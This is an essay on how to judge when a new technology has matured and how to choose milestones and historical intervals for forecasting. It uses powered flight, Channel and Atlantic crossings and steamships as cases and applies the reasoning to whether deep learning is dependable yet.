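# How to tell when a new technology has matured, and how to benchmark progress in machine learning

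## What separates a first demonstration from a mature technology

New technologies usually work badly at first and often take decades to become dependable. The *first demonstration* is the first time a device or method works at all, however poorly. A technology is *mature* when it does its job dependably, at a cost its users accept, without its inventors' help. Historians and economists study the period between the two to explain how industries develop. Forecasters study it to estimate how far a present technology still has to go, and many now ask this about deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind chatbots and image generators.

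### Powered flight as an example

On 17 December 1903 Orville Wright flew for about twelve seconds near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. His diary entry, reproduced in Smithsonian Education's *First Flight*, describes a front rudder so hard to control that the machine would rise suddenly to about ten feet and then dart for the ground. He and his brother Wilbur made four flights that day. The longest lasted just under a minute, and each carried only its pilot.

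Ten years later, people were buying tickets to fly. The St. Petersburg–Tampa Airboat Line, usually credited as the first scheduled passenger airline, operated for three months, from 1 January to 31 March 1914, according to Provenzo (1979), *St. Petersburg-Tampa Airboat Line*. A seat on its flying boat cost $5 for a 23-minute flight across Tampa Bay. The airline carried about 1,200 passengers before the city's subsidy ran out, and it lost money without the subsidy.

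The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 changed this. It seated 21 and crossed the United States in about 15 hours with three refuelling stops, according to Transport Geography's *Selected Transcontinental DC-3 Routes, Late 1930s*. In Smithsonian Magazine's *How the DC-3 Revolutionized Air Travel*, F. Robert van der Linden, a curator at the National Air and Space Museum, says many regard it as the first airliner that could make money just by carrying passengers.

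The first version of a new technology usually seems to be useless. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) gives examples from cases collected by the research group AI Impacts. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a whole day to send a message of a few hundred characters and failed permanently after three weeks. The first laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication. Korzekwa argues that people racing to make something work at all improve the one property they need and sacrifice the others. To get a First World War bomber across the ocean, for instance, they need range and can give up the bombs.

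Korzekwa's counterexample is the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from very scarce material, so its engineers solved many of the practical problems before they tested anything. The gap between a technology first working and becoming useful therefore depends partly on what its builders were asked to produce. Korzekwa says his four patterns are impressions. He did no statistics, his cases came from a list that favoured technologies with clear measures of progress, and he thinks there is a roughly even chance that at least one of the patterns is mostly wrong.

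### Three things people mean by "mature"

People may call a technology mature because it works dependably, because many people pay for it and use it, or because its design has settled and makers now refine one basic plan instead of trying out rivals. A technology often reaches these three points at different times, and a good deal of argument about whether it is mature comes from people using the word in different senses.

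Western Air Express ran a reliable passenger service before air travel had matured. In the late 1920s the philanthropist Harry Guggenheim gave the company $180,000 to find out whether an airline could survive on passenger fares alone. In its first year it flew 5,000 people between Los Angeles and San Francisco with a perfect record for punctuality and safety, but it still needed payments for carrying airmail to survive, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. The design of airliners had not settled either, since the DC-3 was still years away.

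A claim that a technology is dependable can't be checked unless it specifies a failure rate. A statistical rule of thumb is that if nothing goes wrong in $n$ independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. For 5,000 passenger trips, that is one in 1,700, which would be unacceptable to a modern airline. Passengers who share an aeroplane are not independent trials, so the true rate could be even higher.

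A definition of maturity meant for judging whether people can rely on a technology must center on dependability. It should also consider cost, because enough experts with enough money can make almost anything work. For the same reason, it should require that the technology work for people other than its inventors. Orville Wright could fly his machine because he had helped build it and had taught himself how, whereas a DC-3 passenger needed only a ticket. Wide use is good evidence of maturity but shouldn't define it, because a subsidy or a fashion can spread a bad product, and customers may put off buying a good one for years if they would have to change how they work.

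### The settled design

In 1978 William Abernathy and James Utterback published the best-known account of how designs settle. Utterback, in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*, describes three phases. In the *fluid* phase, small firms try out many different products, which are often "crude, expensive, and unreliable" but do something that a few customers badly want. In the *transitional* phase, at least one design becomes stable enough to make in volume, and the makers turn to reworking their factories. The *specific* phase begins when a *dominant design* emerges, a version of the product that forces everyone else to standardise. Firms then compete mainly on price, and they improve the product in small steps because their investment in specialised equipment makes any large change expensive. Utterback's examples include the sealed refrigeration unit in home refrigerators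 and the standardised diesel locomotive.

According to Murmann and Frenken's (2006) review of research on dominant designs, one of the field's central ideas is that effort shifts from developing new products to finding better ways of making them.

The DC-3 was one of Abernathy and Utterback's original cases. In the extracts from their 1978 article in Technology Review's *The Evolution of Innovation* (2010), they find no major innovation in commercial aircraft design between 1936 and the jets of the 1950s. Manufacturers stretched the DC-3 concept and added fittings. Over the same years, the airlines' operating cost per passenger-mile fell by another 50 percent. Progress therefore continued after the design had settled, and jets later replaced that design.

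The model also implies that a test written early in a technology's life may measure something that users turn out not to care about. Utterback writes that in the fluid phase, nobody is sure which aspects of performance matter, many of them are hard to quantify, and their order of importance keeps changing. The criteria become few and well defined only later, with cost and quality the most important.

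It is unclear how well the model applies outside manufacturing. Utterback concedes that the historical data behind it are incomplete. In the model, designs stop changing mostly because retooling a plant is expensive. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so this expense should limit changes to software designs less.

### The S-curve

Another common picture of technical progress is the S-curve. Plot a technology's performance against time, or against the effort people have spent on it, and the line climbs slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as it nears some limit. Sailing ships ran up against the power of the wind. The usual formula is the logistic curve,

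$$P(t)=\frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

where $P(t)$ is performance at time $t$, $L$ is the ceiling, $k$ sets how steep the climb is and $t_0$ is the midpoint, after which growth slows.

Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare recommend using the curve to raise questions, such as which measure of performance to plot, and warn that it is "not a magic forecasting tool". Forecasting from it is hard because, long before the midpoint, the formula is very nearly $L e^{k(t-t_0)}$, which is plain exponential growth. Doubling the ceiling $L$ and moving the midpoint $t_0$ later by $(\ln 2)/k$ leaves this exponential unchanged. A forecaster with only early data therefore cannot tell how high the curve will go, which is what they want to know while the technology is young.

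*Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) tested this by fitting S-curves to counts of research papers in many technical fields and comparing the forecasts with those of ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extends a series from its own past values. The two did about equally well for most fields, but for a minority of emerging technologies the S-curve's average error was about a hundred times larger than ARIMA's. Paper counts are a rough proxy for performance, and the comparison served partly to introduce the paper's own method, but the S-curves failed where the algebra predicts they would.

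Writers on S-curves use "maturity" for the last, flat stretch, when a technology runs into bottlenecks and improves slowly. This is different from being dependable. Computer chips kept improving rapidly through decades in which people relied on them every day, and a technology can also stall while it is still bad. Whether deep learning is still improving fast is therefore a separate question from whether it is dependable yet.

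### Dating the change

Measuring how long a technology takes to mature requires dates, but the change to maturity rarely has a clear one. *Some examples of technology timelines* opens with a remark from a speaker who "can't figure out when" weather forecasts stopped being material for comedians and became part of life.

A *milestone* is a dated event defined so that outsiders can agree whether it has happened. Louis Blériot's flight across the English Channel in 1909 is one possible milestone for aviation. An *interval* is the number of years between a first demonstration and a later milestone of the same technology. The interval from the Wrights' first flight to the first scheduled airline is ten years, and to the DC-3 it is a little over 32. The technology and starting date are the same in both cases, so the choice of milestone alone triples the interval.

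A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. People use it to compare systems over time, whereas a milestone marks a single date. A benchmark score can also serve as a milestone if it is named in advance and a system later reaches it. Whether that milestone marks maturity depends on how closely the tasks resemble the job the system is meant to do.

### Deep learning, and why people disagree about it

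*Deep learning* is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, trained on large amounts of data. A neural network consists of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Training consists of running the network on many examples and adjusting the weights slightly each time to reduce the error.

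Anyone counting the years a technology took to mature has to choose which event was its first demonstration. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks dates the first computational model of a neuron to 1943 and the kind of unit still recognisable in today's networks to 1960. He says deep networks took over image labelling from conventional software in 2012, 69 years after the first model. *Understanding Large Language Models (2026)* reports that deep networks had also passed older statistical methods in machine translation and text classification by 2015.

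Whether deep learning is mature depends first on which of the three meanings is used. Its design looks partly settled. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* describes how the transformer, a type of network that takes in a whole passage of text at once, has dominated language modelling since its introduction in 2017. But *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends (2025)* lists a second widely used type, the diffusion model, for generating images and video.

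Use of AI is broad but uneven. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), a survey of companies by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40 percent of respondents from large organisations were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. Cyprus Mail's *AI investments pay off, but businesses are less prepared for the risks* (2026) reports on a November survey of 3,700 executives by the technology services firm Kyndryl, in which 64 percent saw positive returns from AI, 49 percent of organisations were still experimenting and 24 percent had an AI investment that had failed. McKinsey and Kyndryl both sell advice or services in this market, and the executives' answers are self-reported.

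The sharpest disagreement is over dependability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks. They looked beyond the average score to whether an agent gives the same result when run twice, copes with a rephrased request and can tell when it is likely to be wrong. They found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The models they tested predate those released in autumn 2026, so the numbers may already be out of date, but the distinction between capability and reliability still holds.

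Some of the disagreement is about the future. Brooks's older essay *An Analogy For The State Of AI* compared deep learning with the aeroplanes of 1910, which were full of promise and dangerous to fly, and predicted that something else would replace deep learning. He may be right, but a technology can mature before it is replaced, and people relied on aeroplanes like the DC-3 for years before jets replaced them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, whose argument Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* examines, expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, while others expect them within a few years. That dispute is about how fast use will spread, and people on either side could think today's systems dependable or not.

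Forecasting when a technology will mature involves several steps in a fairly fixed order. The first is to choose the kind of event that marks maturity, preferably before looking up any dates. The next is to record how long many past technologies took to get from first demonstration to that event, and to include those that never matured. These records support a forecast in the form of a range. Only then is it worth choosing milestones and ongoing measures for deep learning, and checking both against what happens when people use the systems.

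## Choosing an event that marks the change

People who try to date the point at which a technology stopped being an experiment usually choose one of three kinds of event: a feat against an outside obstacle, the meeting of a buyer's specification, or the start of regular paid service. Early aeroplanes provide an example of each. On 25 July 1909 Louis Blériot won a newspaper's prize by flying across the English Channel. Five days later, at Fort Myer in Virginia, Orville Wright flew a speed trial for the US Army, which had set out in a contract what an aeroplane had to do before it would pay for one. Four and a half years after that, an airline in Florida began selling tickets. A technology can reach any of these milestones while it is still far from dependable, but its faults will be different in each case.

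### A feat against a fixed obstacle

The Channel flight began as a newspaper promotion. Lord Northcliffe, the owner of the *Daily Mail*, offered £500 in 1908 for the first flight and doubled it to £1,000 when nobody came forward, according to EBSCO's *First Airplane Flight Across the English Channel*. The RAF Museum's *Louis Blériot and the first Channel crossing* puts that at about £120,000 in today's money. Pilots could fly in either direction, but only between sunrise and sunset and in a heavier-than-air machine with no other support. The last condition ruled out balloons, which had first crossed in 1785. Northcliffe expected Wilbur Wright to try, according to *Crossing the Channel*, but Wilbur would not risk his only aeroplane over water.

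Hubert Latham, a rich sportsman and the public's favourite, went first, on 19 July 1909. He wrote in *The Conquest of the Air* that he was about 1,000 feet up when he heard the engine misfiring. He tried to fix it, but it stopped within seconds, and he glided down to the sea to wait for the destroyer escorting him. By one later account, the aeroplane's designer told a reporter that they had proved the Channel could be flown, but the prize rules required Latham to reach the other side. He tried again on 27 July, two days after Blériot's success, and his engine failed again when he was minutes from Dover.

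Blériot made car headlamps for a living and had spent most of the profits on aeroplanes. In *Conquest of the Air*, he described passing his escort ship ten minutes after take-off, then looking round and seeing neither the ship nor France nor England. For the next ten minutes he had nothing to steer by, so he kept his hands and feet still and let the aeroplane drift. When the coast appeared, he found that the wind had carried him well to the east of Dover. He flew back along the cliffs and turned in at a gap, where the wind spun him round. He cut the engine about 65 feet up, and the aeroplane fell straight onto the grass. According to EBSCO, the flight lasted 37 minutes and ended in his fifty-first crash, which broke the propeller and smashed the landing gear.

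The Channel was a good test of aeroplanes partly because its width was fixed long before they were invented, whereas an inventor arranging a demonstration can choose a field and a distance to suit what the machine can already do.

The Channel crossing also demanded several abilities at once. Distance records in those years usually depended on how long the engine ran before it failed, according to Historic Wings (2012). A pilot over farmland could land when that happened, but Blériot was over water and had left even a life raft behind to save weight. He also had to hold a course in wind and mist and then land somewhere he had never seen. Good control could not make up for a bad engine, and Latham's two attempts both ended in engine failure.

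The result was also easy to check, even though the records were poor. Flight (1909), a British aviation magazine, doubted that anyone had timed the crossing reliably, since Blériot carried neither a watch nor a compass. It named a police constable as the only eyewitness to the landing. The wireless operators at Dover never spotted the aeroplane, and several papers printed fake photographs of it over the sea. But people could tell that he had crossed without knowing his exact time, because a crowd in France had watched him leave, his aeroplane was in a meadow in Dover, and by Monday morning Londoners were viewing it in Selfridges, the department store.

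A milestone based on speed would have been hard to judge, because accounts of Blériot's Channel flight differ. *Flight* estimated that he flew 31 miles at about 45 miles an hour, while HistoryNet's *First to Cross the English Channel by Plane* gives 23.2 miles at an average of 39. If the prize had required 40 miles an hour, it might still be unclear whether he had won.

### A buyer's specification

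The Army's contract with the Wrights was worth $25,000. The aeroplane had to carry two men, reach 65 kilometres an hour and have a range of 200 kilometres, and the brothers had to train three pilots, according to a column in Engineering News. The Army would also pay a bonus of $2,500 for every mile per hour above the required speed. The column is a modern retelling, so the accuracy of these terms depends on its author's reading of the history.

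The Army's terms were much more demanding than Northcliffe's. The aircraft had to fly at least four times as far as Blériot did, while carrying a second person. The bonus was sensible because a pass mark alone gives the seller no reason to exceed it and gives a historian no way to tell a narrow pass from an easy one.

The clause about training pilots is the most useful one for judging maturity, because an army has to be able to use what it buys without the inventors' help. *Flight* praised Blériot for being both the engineer and the pilot of his machine. That made his crossing more impressive, but weaker evidence that anyone else could do the same.

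Even a detailed specification leaves the seller some room. The first trainee to go up was Lieutenant Benjamin Foulois, who weighed 59 kilograms, and Engineering News calls him the perfect choice from the Wrights' point of view. A light passenger makes an aeroplane seem more capable, so a careful buyer specifies the weight as well as the number of people. Specifications are also biased in a way that an obstacle like the Channel is not, because buyers write them after hearing what sellers think they can deliver, and can renegotiate if the seller falls short. Buyers also write them for their own purposes, so an army might pay for a scouting machine that no airline would buy.

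Blériot's crossing and Orville's speed trial both took place about five and a half years after the first flight at Kitty Hawk. It was luck that they fell in the same week, but a newspaper owner and an army wanted quite different things from an aeroplane, and both tests were met within days of each other. That is some reason to think that 1909 was a real turning point and that the prize alone did not create it.

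### Regular paid service

Atlantic steamships illustrate what we can learn from a paid service that we can't learn from a single feat. Sailing ships usually took six weeks to cross westward against the wind, as Vaclav Smil recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *Crossing the Atlantic* (2018). In 1838 the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel had just finished the *Great Western*, the world's largest passenger ship, for a planned route between Bristol and New York. A rival company wanted to reach New York first, so it chartered the *Sirius*, a small paddle steamer from the London–Cork route, and sent it from Ireland on 4 April, four days before the *Great Western* left.

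The *Sirius* carried almost enough coal to reach New York. Its crew burned several drums of resin to cover the rest of the distance and arrived on 22 April, after about 18 and a half days. The *Great Western* arrived the next day after 15 and a half days, with 200 tonnes of coal left.

Choosing between these two ships changes the date of the milestone by one day, but their voyages are very different evidence. The *Sirius* shows that a steamship could just about reach New York if its owners were desperate to win. The *Great Western*'s spare coal suggests that it could have made the same trip in worse weather, and its owners had built it to go back and forth for years. According to IEEE Spectrum, another steamship, the *Royal William*, had crossed in the easier eastward direction in 1833, after stopping in Nova Scotia for coal. If the milestone is worded as "first steamship across the Atlantic",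 without a direction, its date is therefore five years earlier.

A regular service has to run on ordinary days, at a price that passengers will pay, with a crew who didn't design the machine, so it is the closest of the three kinds of event to maturity as defined in the previous section. But an opening date alone proves little. The Florida airline of 1914, for example, did not outlast its subsidy. A better milestone would be a service still running without a subsidy some years after opening.

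The drawback is that such an event comes late, sometimes decades after the feat. The reasons sometimes have little to do with the machine. People may not want to go where it goes, or a government may forbid it. John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919. Piston-engined airliners later took 14 hours or more to cross, and by 1958 the Boeing 707 was making regular flights between London and New York in under eight hours, according to IEEE Spectrum. That was 39 years after Alcock and Brown's flight, though counting the piston airliners as good enough would give a shorter interval.

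### Why the first success is usually a poor machine

Alcock and Brown flew a modified bomber along the shortest reasonable route and crash-landed in Ireland. Korzekwa lists their flight among the firsts that had little or no practical value, along with the telegraph cable of 1858 and the laser. (He says the cable lasted three weeks, while AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* says six.) He also includes the first apparatus for purifying penicillin, which did not produce enough of the drug to save the first patient.

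His explanation, that people racing to be first give up everything except the property they need, matters when choosing an event. Theodore Maiman won the race to build a laser in 1960 while his competitors worked on designs with clearer practical uses that were much harder to get right. A prize for being first therefore rewards the team with the least practical design that still meets the rules. Blériot's missing life raft and the *Sirius*'s empty coal bunkers fit this pattern.

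Korzekwa also argues that progress speeds up once a poor first version exists, because its makers have ignored many easy improvements and can now learn from using it. The table gives his examples as doubling times. The explosives figures are converted from his percentages and exclude the enormous jump in 1945.

| What people measured | New method | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
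| Speed across the Atlantic | Steamships | about 300 years | about 50 years |
| Speed across the Atlantic | Aircraft | about 50 years | under 20 years |
| Telecommunications (bandwidth times distance) | Optical fibre | 6 years | 2 years |
| Intensity of artificial light | Laser | about 10 years | 6 months |
| Explosive energy per unit of mass | Nuclear weapons | about 380 years | about 18 months |

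The laser's intensity doubled every six months for 15 years, a roughly billionfold increase. Surgeons were using lasers on eyes within 18 months of the invention. The ten-year figure for earlier lights is a weak baseline, however, because it averages over uneven progress. Korzekwa's chart shows almost no progress for 130 years after 1800, then a steep rise that included the explosive flashes built for the Manhattan Project. Progress was already fast when the laser arrived, so comparing the laser with the average since 1800 exaggerates the change. Korzekwa noticed similar periods of faster progress before many other famous inventions and suspects that technology in general may have been accelerating over those centuries.

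He considers the speeding-up of progress a less reliable pattern than the poor first versions. Computer hardware, for example, has kept to a remarkably smooth trend through several changes of technology. The table is also limited as evidence of maturity, because each row measures a single property, such as speed or brightness, and a laser can get a billion times brighter without becoming any less likely to break.

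A reader of AI Impacts' cross-post of the essay pointed out that most of the examples come from an earlier search for sudden jumps in technology (Grace 2020), and that computers, guns and mobile phones developed more gradually. Korzekwa replied that this was basically right. The reader also suggested that AI might resemble tall buildings, which people make by scaling up something that already exists. Korzekwa thought this was possible but unlikely, because the AI abilities people worry about are worth far more than extra height.

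Another commenter disputed Korzekwa's explanation of the atomic bomb, which relied on the scarcity of material and the hurry of wartime. The commenter argued that physics alone ruled out a feeble first version, because a bomb needs a critical mass of material and any critical mass makes a huge explosion. Korzekwa answered that a poor first bomb would have been too big and heavy to fit in an aircraft, though its yield would not have been much lower. The Hiroshima bomb used something like a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, so nobody could afford to build a few bad ones and learn from them, whereas researchers could build bad lasers cheaply and did. If he is right, the cost of each attempt helps determine how far the first success is from a useful product. He says the first version of an important AI method could also be powerful straight away if a government spent billions on it.

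The same commenter complained that people can pick a technology, a measure and a period to fit whatever story they want to tell. This is a fair criticism of much writing about technological history, and it applies to the choice of milestones too. Choosing the event before looking up its date removes some of that freedom.

### What a first crossing proves

A first crossing shows that a machine can do a job its inventor did not design as a demonstration. This was good evidence that the aeroplane had left the experimental stage. According to *Flight*, Blériot had already sold 15 of his machines, and those sales are probably better evidence than the crossing.

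Other flights across the Channel suggest caution about generalising from this. John Lienhard lists several in University of Houston's *Crossing the English Channel*. A balloon crossed in 1785, soon after the first ascents in Paris, but balloons go where the wind takes them, and nobody flew one from France to England until 1883. In 1979 Bryan Allen pedalled across in the *Gossamer Albatross*, a 75-pound aeroplane. The flight took three hours and won him £100,000. Of the three kinds of flying machine on Lienhard's list, only the aeroplane with an engine became a normal means of travel.

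Luck is another reason to be cautious. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and that $n$ people try independently. The chance that at least one of them gets across is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a machine works only one time in ten and people make 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 88 percent. A big enough prize can therefore attract enough attempts to produce a successful crossing by an unsafe machine. Three aeroplanes set off across the Channel in July 1909 and one arrived. Three attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result doesn't suggest that the aeroplanes were dependable.

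Requiring ten successes in a row would be a much stricter test. A machine that works 10 percent of the time would have a one in ten billion chance of passing. One that works 90 percent of the time would pass about 35 percent of the time, and one that works 99 percent of the time would pass about 90 percent of the time. These figures hold if the attempts are independent and nobody restarts the count after a failure.

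Blériot also chose to take off during a short calm between two spells of bad weather, the day after half a gale. The crossing didn't have to make economic sense either. EBSCO reports an estimate that he had spent about $150,000 building aeroplanes by then, and the prize was worth about $5,000. So the flight gave almost no information about how an aeroplane would do in ordinary weather or what a passenger would have to pay.

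### The sceptics after the crossing

Plenty of well-informed people still doubted that aeroplanes would be of much use. In December 1909, after Wilbur Wright had flown up the Hudson River, *The Engineering Magazine* saw no reason why the Wrights should not go on to fly thousands of feet high or hundreds of miles, but it wrote of the aeroplane, in a passage reprinted by Gizmodo, "We do not believe it will ever be a commercial vehicle at all." The magazine said that aeroplanes depended on weather that most places have for only a small part of the year, though they might be good for scouting and carrying messages in war. In January 1910, after the French pilot Léon Delagrange died in a crash at Bordeaux, the *Literary Digest* asked whether the aeroplane belonged with the tightrope and the loop-the-loop.

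The sceptics had most of their facts right. Aeroplanes did depend on the weather, and pilots were dying in them. *The Engineering Magazine* was also right that records for height and distance would not by themselves make a business. But it was wrong to treat the faults of 1909 as permanent. An airline was selling tickets a little over four years later, and the DC-3 was flying within about 27 years. Anyone who expected reliable air travel by 1912 because of the crossing would also have been wrong.

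EBSCO describes the crossing's effect on public opinion more modestly. Most people had thought of the aeroplane as a rich person's toy, and now they could see that it might have practical uses. A much stronger conclusion does not seem to have been justified.

Korzekwa found that experts were usually still arguing about which methods would work until one of the methods worked. The engineers of the first Atlantic cable disagreed about how signals travel along a very long wire, and few of the people trying to build a laser expected Maiman's design to succeed. It is therefore better to date an early achievement by an event than by expert agreement.

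Brooks compares deep learning to the aeroplanes of 1910, the year after Blériot flew across the English Channel. By this analogy, a technology can still be dangerous to rely on after a famous achievement like Blériot's. He doesn't propose any single event as a test of when AI has matured.

### A checklist for choosing an event

- Decide what the event is supposed to show. A single feat can mark the end of the experimental stage. Maturity needs a service or product that people kept using for a stated number of years. If both questions matter, choose two events.
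- Write the event down before looking up any dates, preferably with someone who expects a different answer.
- Prefer a task that existed before the technology did, as the Channel did, or one that a buyer needed for reasons of their own.
- Look for a *degenerate solution*, a way of meeting the milestone's wording without the ability it was meant to show. Northcliffe's rules excluded balloons for this reason. State the direction, the stops, the load and any outside help.
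- Choose an outcome that outsiders can check from poor records. Arriving on the other side is better than averaging 40 miles an hour.
- Record the failed attempts as well as the successful one, and ask for repeated successes if the question is about dependability.
- Require that someone other than the inventor can operate the machine.
- Say what conditions it must work in, what it may cost and who is paying. A machine that needs a calm morning or a city's subsidy may still be years from maturity.

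## Collecting the historical intervals

After choosing a milestone, the next step is to find each technology's start date and the date it reached the milestone, then calculate the time between them. Few inventions have a single agreed start date, so the rule for choosing one needs to be fixed in advance, just as the milestone does.

The English Channel and the Atlantic are good test cases because people have tried one machine after another on both. A workable rule starts the interval in the year a full-sized device first carried a person or a message without outside help, however badly. The interval ends in the year such a device first got a person or a readable message across, in either direction, without relying on older technology for much of the trip.

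### The Channel

The table gives the usual dates. The last column holds the dates that a critic could reasonably prefer, with the interval each would produce.

| Technology | First demonstration | First Channel crossing | Years | Disputed dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon | 1783 | 1785 | 2 | |
| Telegraph cable | 1837 | 1851 | 14 | Start in 1833: 18. End in 1850: 13 |
| Radio | 1895 | 1899 | 4 | Start in 1888: 11 |
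| Aeroplane | 1903 | 1909 | 6 | |
| Hovercraft | 1959 | 1959 | 0 | Start in 1955: 4 |
| Human-powered aircraft | 1961 | 1979 | 18 | Start in the 1930s: 40 or more |

Subtracting calendar years can make an interval wrong by up to a year. The table lists two years for the balloon, which took less than 14 months (21 November 1783 to 7 January 1785), and zero for the hovercraft, which crossed the Channel about six weeks after its first public run. An error of up to a year hardly matters for human-powered aircraft, but it is a large part of the balloon's interval.

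Most of the disputes are about what counts as the same technology. Heinrich Hertz produced radio waves and detected them across a room in 1888, but he wasn't trying to send messages. Guglielmo Marconi was trying to do that by 1895. A few people pedalled aircraft through the air in the 1930s after a catapult or a stretched cable had launched them. The rule excludes those flights because they had outside help, so the entry for human-powered flight starts in 1961, when a machine built by students at Southampton University took off by pedalling alone.

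The hovercraft's interval of zero is correct under the rule but misleading, because its builders did most of the work before the interval starts. Christopher Cockerell tested the idea in 1955 with a pair of tins and an air blower, and engineers then spent several years designing a craft that could go to sea. Korzekwa's account of the atomic bomb is similar. A very short interval may therefore mean only that the builders kept their bad versions small or private.

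Sources can disagree about whether to count the Channel cable of 1850, which carried a few garbled signals and failed within about a day, or the cable of 1851, which stayed in use for years. The choice changes the interval by only one year, but the same kind of choice matters more for the Atlantic cables.

### The Atlantic

| Technology | First demonstration | First Atlantic crossing | Years | Disputed dates |
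|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamship | 1807 | 1838 | 31 | Several, from 12 to 55 |
| Telegraph cable | 1837 | 1858 | 21 | End in 1866: 29 |
| Radio | 1895 | 1901 | 6 | End in 1902: 7 |
| Aeroplane | 1903 | 1919 | 16 | |
| Balloon | 1783 | 1978 | 195 | Airship in 1919: 136 |
| Hovercraft | 1959 | none by 2026 | at least 67 | |
| Human-powered aircraft | 1961 | none by 2026 | at least 65 | |

The shortest ocean route is roughly 90 times as long as the Channel is wide at its narrowest. Radio crossed the ocean only two years after it crossed the Channel, cables seven years after, aeroplanes ten and balloons 193. Aeroplanes could carry more fuel and radio could use bigger transmitters, but a balloonist has to stay up for days in whatever wind there is. So a technology can pass one milestone quickly and be extremely slow to pass another that looks like a larger version of it.

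Marconi's date rests on weak evidence. In December 1901 he and an assistant in Newfoundland reported hearing three faint clicks, Morse code for the letter S, from a transmitter in Cornwall. They had no recording, and engineers have doubted the claim ever since. By the end of 1902 he had sent whole messages across the Atlantic from Nova Scotia, so rejecting the 1901 claim moves the date by only a year.

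The first Atlantic cable, laid in 1858, worked badly and failed within weeks. The *Great Eastern* laid a lasting one in 1866, and using that date makes the interval 29 years instead of 21. Under the rule as written, the date is 1858, because a readable message got across, but 1866 is more useful to someone asking when a merchant could depend on the telegraph. Recording both dates takes little effort, and the eight years between them measure how long it took to get from the first message to a dependable service.

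The steamship is the worst case in either table because several ships have some claim to the first steam crossing of the Atlantic. The *Savannah* crossed in 1819, but it was a sailing ship with an engine, and its crew ran the engine for only about 80 hours of the roughly four-week voyage. The *Royal William* steamed much more of the way in 1833, though its crew had to stop the engines at intervals to clear salt from the boilers. The *Sirius* and the *Great Western* followed in 1838.

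The start date is just as uncertain. The Marquis de Jouffroy d'Abbans drove a steamboat up the Saône at Lyon for about a quarter of an hour in 1783, but many histories begin with the steamboat service that Robert Fulton opened on the Hudson River in 1807.

| | *Savannah*, 1819 | *Royal William*, 1833 | *Sirius*, 1838 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with Jouffroy, 1783 | 36 years | 50 years | 55 years |
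| Start with Fulton, 1807 | 12 years | 26 years | 31 years |

Under the rule, the interval should be 55 years. Jouffroy's boat was full-sized and it moved, which makes it comparable to the aeroplane of 1903. Fulton's boat was already a business, so it was more like the Florida airline of 1914. The telegraph has the same problem to a lesser degree. The 1837 date marks the demonstrations that led to commercial telegraphs, but Carl Friedrich Gauss and Wilhelm Weber had been sending messages across Göttingen since 1833.

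Popular histories tend to start with the first successful version of a technology and leave out the feeble ones before it. Start dates taken from them therefore make old technologies seem to have matured faster than they did. The aeroplane is mostly an exception, because the Wrights' first version is famous even though it was feeble.

### Technologies that never arrived

Nobody has crossed the Atlantic by hovercraft or pedal-powered aircraft, so the intervals for these technologies have no end date. Statisticians call such entries *censored cases* because only a minimum interval is known. The easiest mistake when collecting intervals is to leave these cases out, which makes the average too short.

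In the Atlantic table, the five completed intervals have a median of 21 years. Adding the two censored cases, the hovercraft and the pedalled aircraft, raises the median to 31 years. That figure will stay the same however long the two take to cross, because both have already gone more than 31 years without crossing. The mean does depend on how long they take, and it can't be calculated if either never crosses.

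Failures are harder to find than successes because books about inventions mostly cover the ones that worked. One approach is to start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as the entrants for a prize or the forecasts in an old trade magazine, and follow every item on it. Many such lists would include flying cars, which have had prototypes since at least 1926 but are still hardly used for commuting.

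The spread of nuclear weapons is an unusual case in which people have counted the failures, though they counted countries rather than technologies. By one count, 34 countries have tried to get the bomb and nine have succeeded. Those nine took 14 years on average, with a standard deviation of 13. The countries that failed spent about 20 years trying, leaving aside six whose history is unclear. Someone who studied only the nine successes would learn that a bomb takes about 14 years but would miss that most attempts fail. Some of the countries counted as failures gave up after their governments decided they didn't want the weapon.

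### Technologies with no clear finish

Some technologies arrive gradually, so their arrival has no clear date. *The Times* printed its first daily weather forecasts in 1861, and by the next spring other newspapers were making fun of them. In 1950 a team using the early computer ENIAC produced a good 24-hour forecast, but it took about 24 hours to calculate. Forecasters began using computers in earnest around 1955, satellites followed, and forecasts kept improving. Someone collecting historical intervals could record any of these dates, but none marks the year forecasts became dependable.

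The glass contact lenses of 1888 were bearable for a couple of hours. Smaller lenses that covered only the cornea arrived in 1949, and people could wear them for up to 16 hours, so the interval is 61 years if the test is all-day wear. Softer and more breathable lenses came in the 1970s and 1980s, so a stricter test could add about 30 years.

Language technology has had long intervals too, and their length depends heavily on how broad the task is. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a machine that translated 49 selected Russian sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words, and its makers expected to solve translation within three to five years. By 1977, 23 years later, a Canadian system was translating about 80,000 words of weather bulletins a day from English into French, a narrow task with a small vocabulary and repetitive sentences. Google Translate adopted neural networks in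 2016, 62 years after the demonstration, and many users would say that machine translation of ordinary text matured around then.

Speech recognition took about as long. Bell Labs built a machine that recognised spoken digits in 1952, and Apple's Siri appeared in 2011. Companies sold dictation software from 1990, but users had to pause after every word.

### Thirteen technologies with one definition

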